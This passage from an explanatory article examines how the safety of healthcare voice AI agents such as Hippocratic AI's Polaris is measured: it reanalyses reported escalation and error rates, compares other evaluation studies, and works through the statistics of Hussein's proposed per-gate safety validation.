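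A change in the mix of calls could explain some of this. If the company added many scheduling calls, the share of calls that needed a nurse would fall even if the guards stayed the same. But if only clinical calls led to escalations, and at an unchanged rate, the share of clinical calls would have had to fall to less than a quarter of its June level to explain the whole decline.

The other explanation is that the company didn't count needless escalations as errors. The paper's wording supports this. It describes the earlier version as escalating too often, but if needless escalations counted as errors, an error rate of 0.32% would leave little room for them among escalations that made up 3.4% of calls. If they weren't counted, the errors were mostly missed escalations, and the share of calls needing a human that were missed in August was around 8% or more. For example, if half of the 770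 escalations were needless, only 455 calls needed a human (385 escalated and 70 missed), and 15% of those were missed.

These calculations assume that the 0.07% is a share of connected calls, as the totals suggest, and that the company used the same definitions in June and August. They don't show that the new version missed more patients than the old one. If all escalation errors were misses, Polaris 3 missed 320 calls per 100,000, and Polaris 4 missed 70. Escalations and misses can both fall if the follow-up questions work well, but a hospital can't confirm that from the published rates.

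Reviewers classed all of the 0.07% as harmless. That is reassuring if the patient had mild swelling and a nurse was due to call the next day anyway. But if reviewers judged harm only from the transcript, they could have missed a patient who should have spoken to a nurse about digoxin and became ill after the call.

The company's running totals don't establish reliability either. Its home page lists more than 323 million patient interactions, more than 31,000 patients escalated appropriately to nursing care, and no incidents of harm. If each interaction were a call, the escalation rate would be about 0.01%. The 2026 paper mentions 115 million interactions and ten million calls, which suggests around 11 interactions per call and an escalation rate of about 0.11%, still only a seventh of the rate in August 2025. The count of 31,000 may cover only some kinds of escalation, but the page doesn't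 define it. "No incidents of harm" is also hard to interpret without knowing how the company would learn of harm that occurred days after a call.

### Evidence beyond Polaris

A study of a Parkinson's disease chatbot uses a design that would answer several of these questions. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, analysed all 2,035 conversations from the system's first 129 days of public use in Germany. An automated check sorted every conversation, and experts reviewed the flagged ones. The researchers then sampled conversations that the check had passed, to estimate how many problems it had missed. The design has a clear unit (the conversation), a complete denominator and a way to measure the check's sensitivity. The chatbot works in text and gives information about a disease, so its results won't carry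 over to phone calls about a patient's own medicines. The number of conversations is also modest, so a danger that arises once in a thousand conversations would appear about twice.

Included Health, a US healthcare company, reviewed its own text assistant more closely. In a pilot between June and August 2025, clinicians read all clinical interactions every day for seven weeks. They judged 96% of responses clinically accurate and found no unaddressed safety risk. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the assistant was worse than Polaris, at 99.9%, because closer review tends to find more errors. The two figures also cover different things, since Included Health's reviewers scored clinical responses, while the Polaris figure includes all connected calls, many of them short or administrative.

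Simulation can test how a system handles dangers that are too rare or serious to wait for on real calls. The automated rater in *MATRIX* detected hazards in simulated dialogues with high sensitivity. But it looked for failures after each conversation, so its result can't show how often a guard would prevent them on a live call.

Adams and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the risk of the task. Usability tests and practical evaluations may be enough for a scheduling agent. For agents that recommend treatment, they want randomised trials that measure patients' outcomes, and they expect many clinicians to hesitate until large prospective studies or trials exist. This division is sensible but hard to maintain on the phone. Parikh describes a caller who asked for a neurology appointment because they had just been struck by lightning. An agent that booked the appointment correctly would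 have passed a scheduling test, even though the caller needed urgent care.

In a November 2026 NEJM interview, *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, the chief executive describes delaying a launch while his team tested safety, building several safeguards into each conversation, and refusing to call the agent a nurse. He also recounts a use connected with hospice care in which the technology didn't give families the emotional support they needed. These are signs of caution, but they don't answer the questions about denominators or missed escalations. The hospice case also shows a limit of the harm grades, since an agent can give a grieving family accurate information and still be the wrong choice for the call.

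### Gates that a good average can't offset

In an overall score, strong results can offset weak ones. For example, an agent that handles 980 routine test calls perfectly but misses 5 of 20 calls in which a patient describes an emergency would score 99.5%, despite missing a quarter of the emergencies.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes safety gates to prevent this. Before testing, the evaluators define the agent's intended use and the critical failures that clinicians will look for. The agent must then pass each gate separately, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for a failure. The proposal, published online in October 2026, covers six areas:

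- recognising the words that matter clinically
- preserving the patient's meaning
- fitting local clinical practice
- recognising risk and reaching a human who can respond
- making sure the patient understands what they hear and can act on it
- governance across the other five

Hussein illustrates the gates with a hypothetical follow-up call in Somali after an operation. The agent performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and that failure alone could stop a hospital from using it. A test across all languages might contain so few Somali calls that missing the sign would hardly change the average. The fifth area usefully adds to the measures used for Polaris, because correct advice about digoxin doesn't help a patient who misheard it.

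Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal. It sets no universal thresholds, so each hospital would have to choose its own. A strict gate can reject good systems. For example, if an agent must catch all 60 emergencies in a test, an agent that misses 5% of emergencies has only a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰). An agent that misses 1% has a 55% chance, so the gate would reject almost half of such agents.

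A larger test better separates agents with low miss rates from those with high ones. With 300 emergencies and up to six misses allowed, an agent with a 1% miss rate would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a 5% miss rate less than 1% of the time. Clinicians may still find it hard to approve a rule that allows six missed emergencies. Using several gates also increases the chance of rejecting a safe agent, just as errors accumulate across several guards. If each of six gates wrongly rejects a safe agent 10% of the time, independently of the others, 47% of safe agents will fail at least one.

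To apply the gates to the invented call, a hospital would also need separate miss rates for indirect remarks about suicide and for overdoses of high-risk medicines, both measured on audio instead of clean text. It would need to know how often a nurse answered when the system tried to transfer the call. A single score for correct advice doesn't provide these results.
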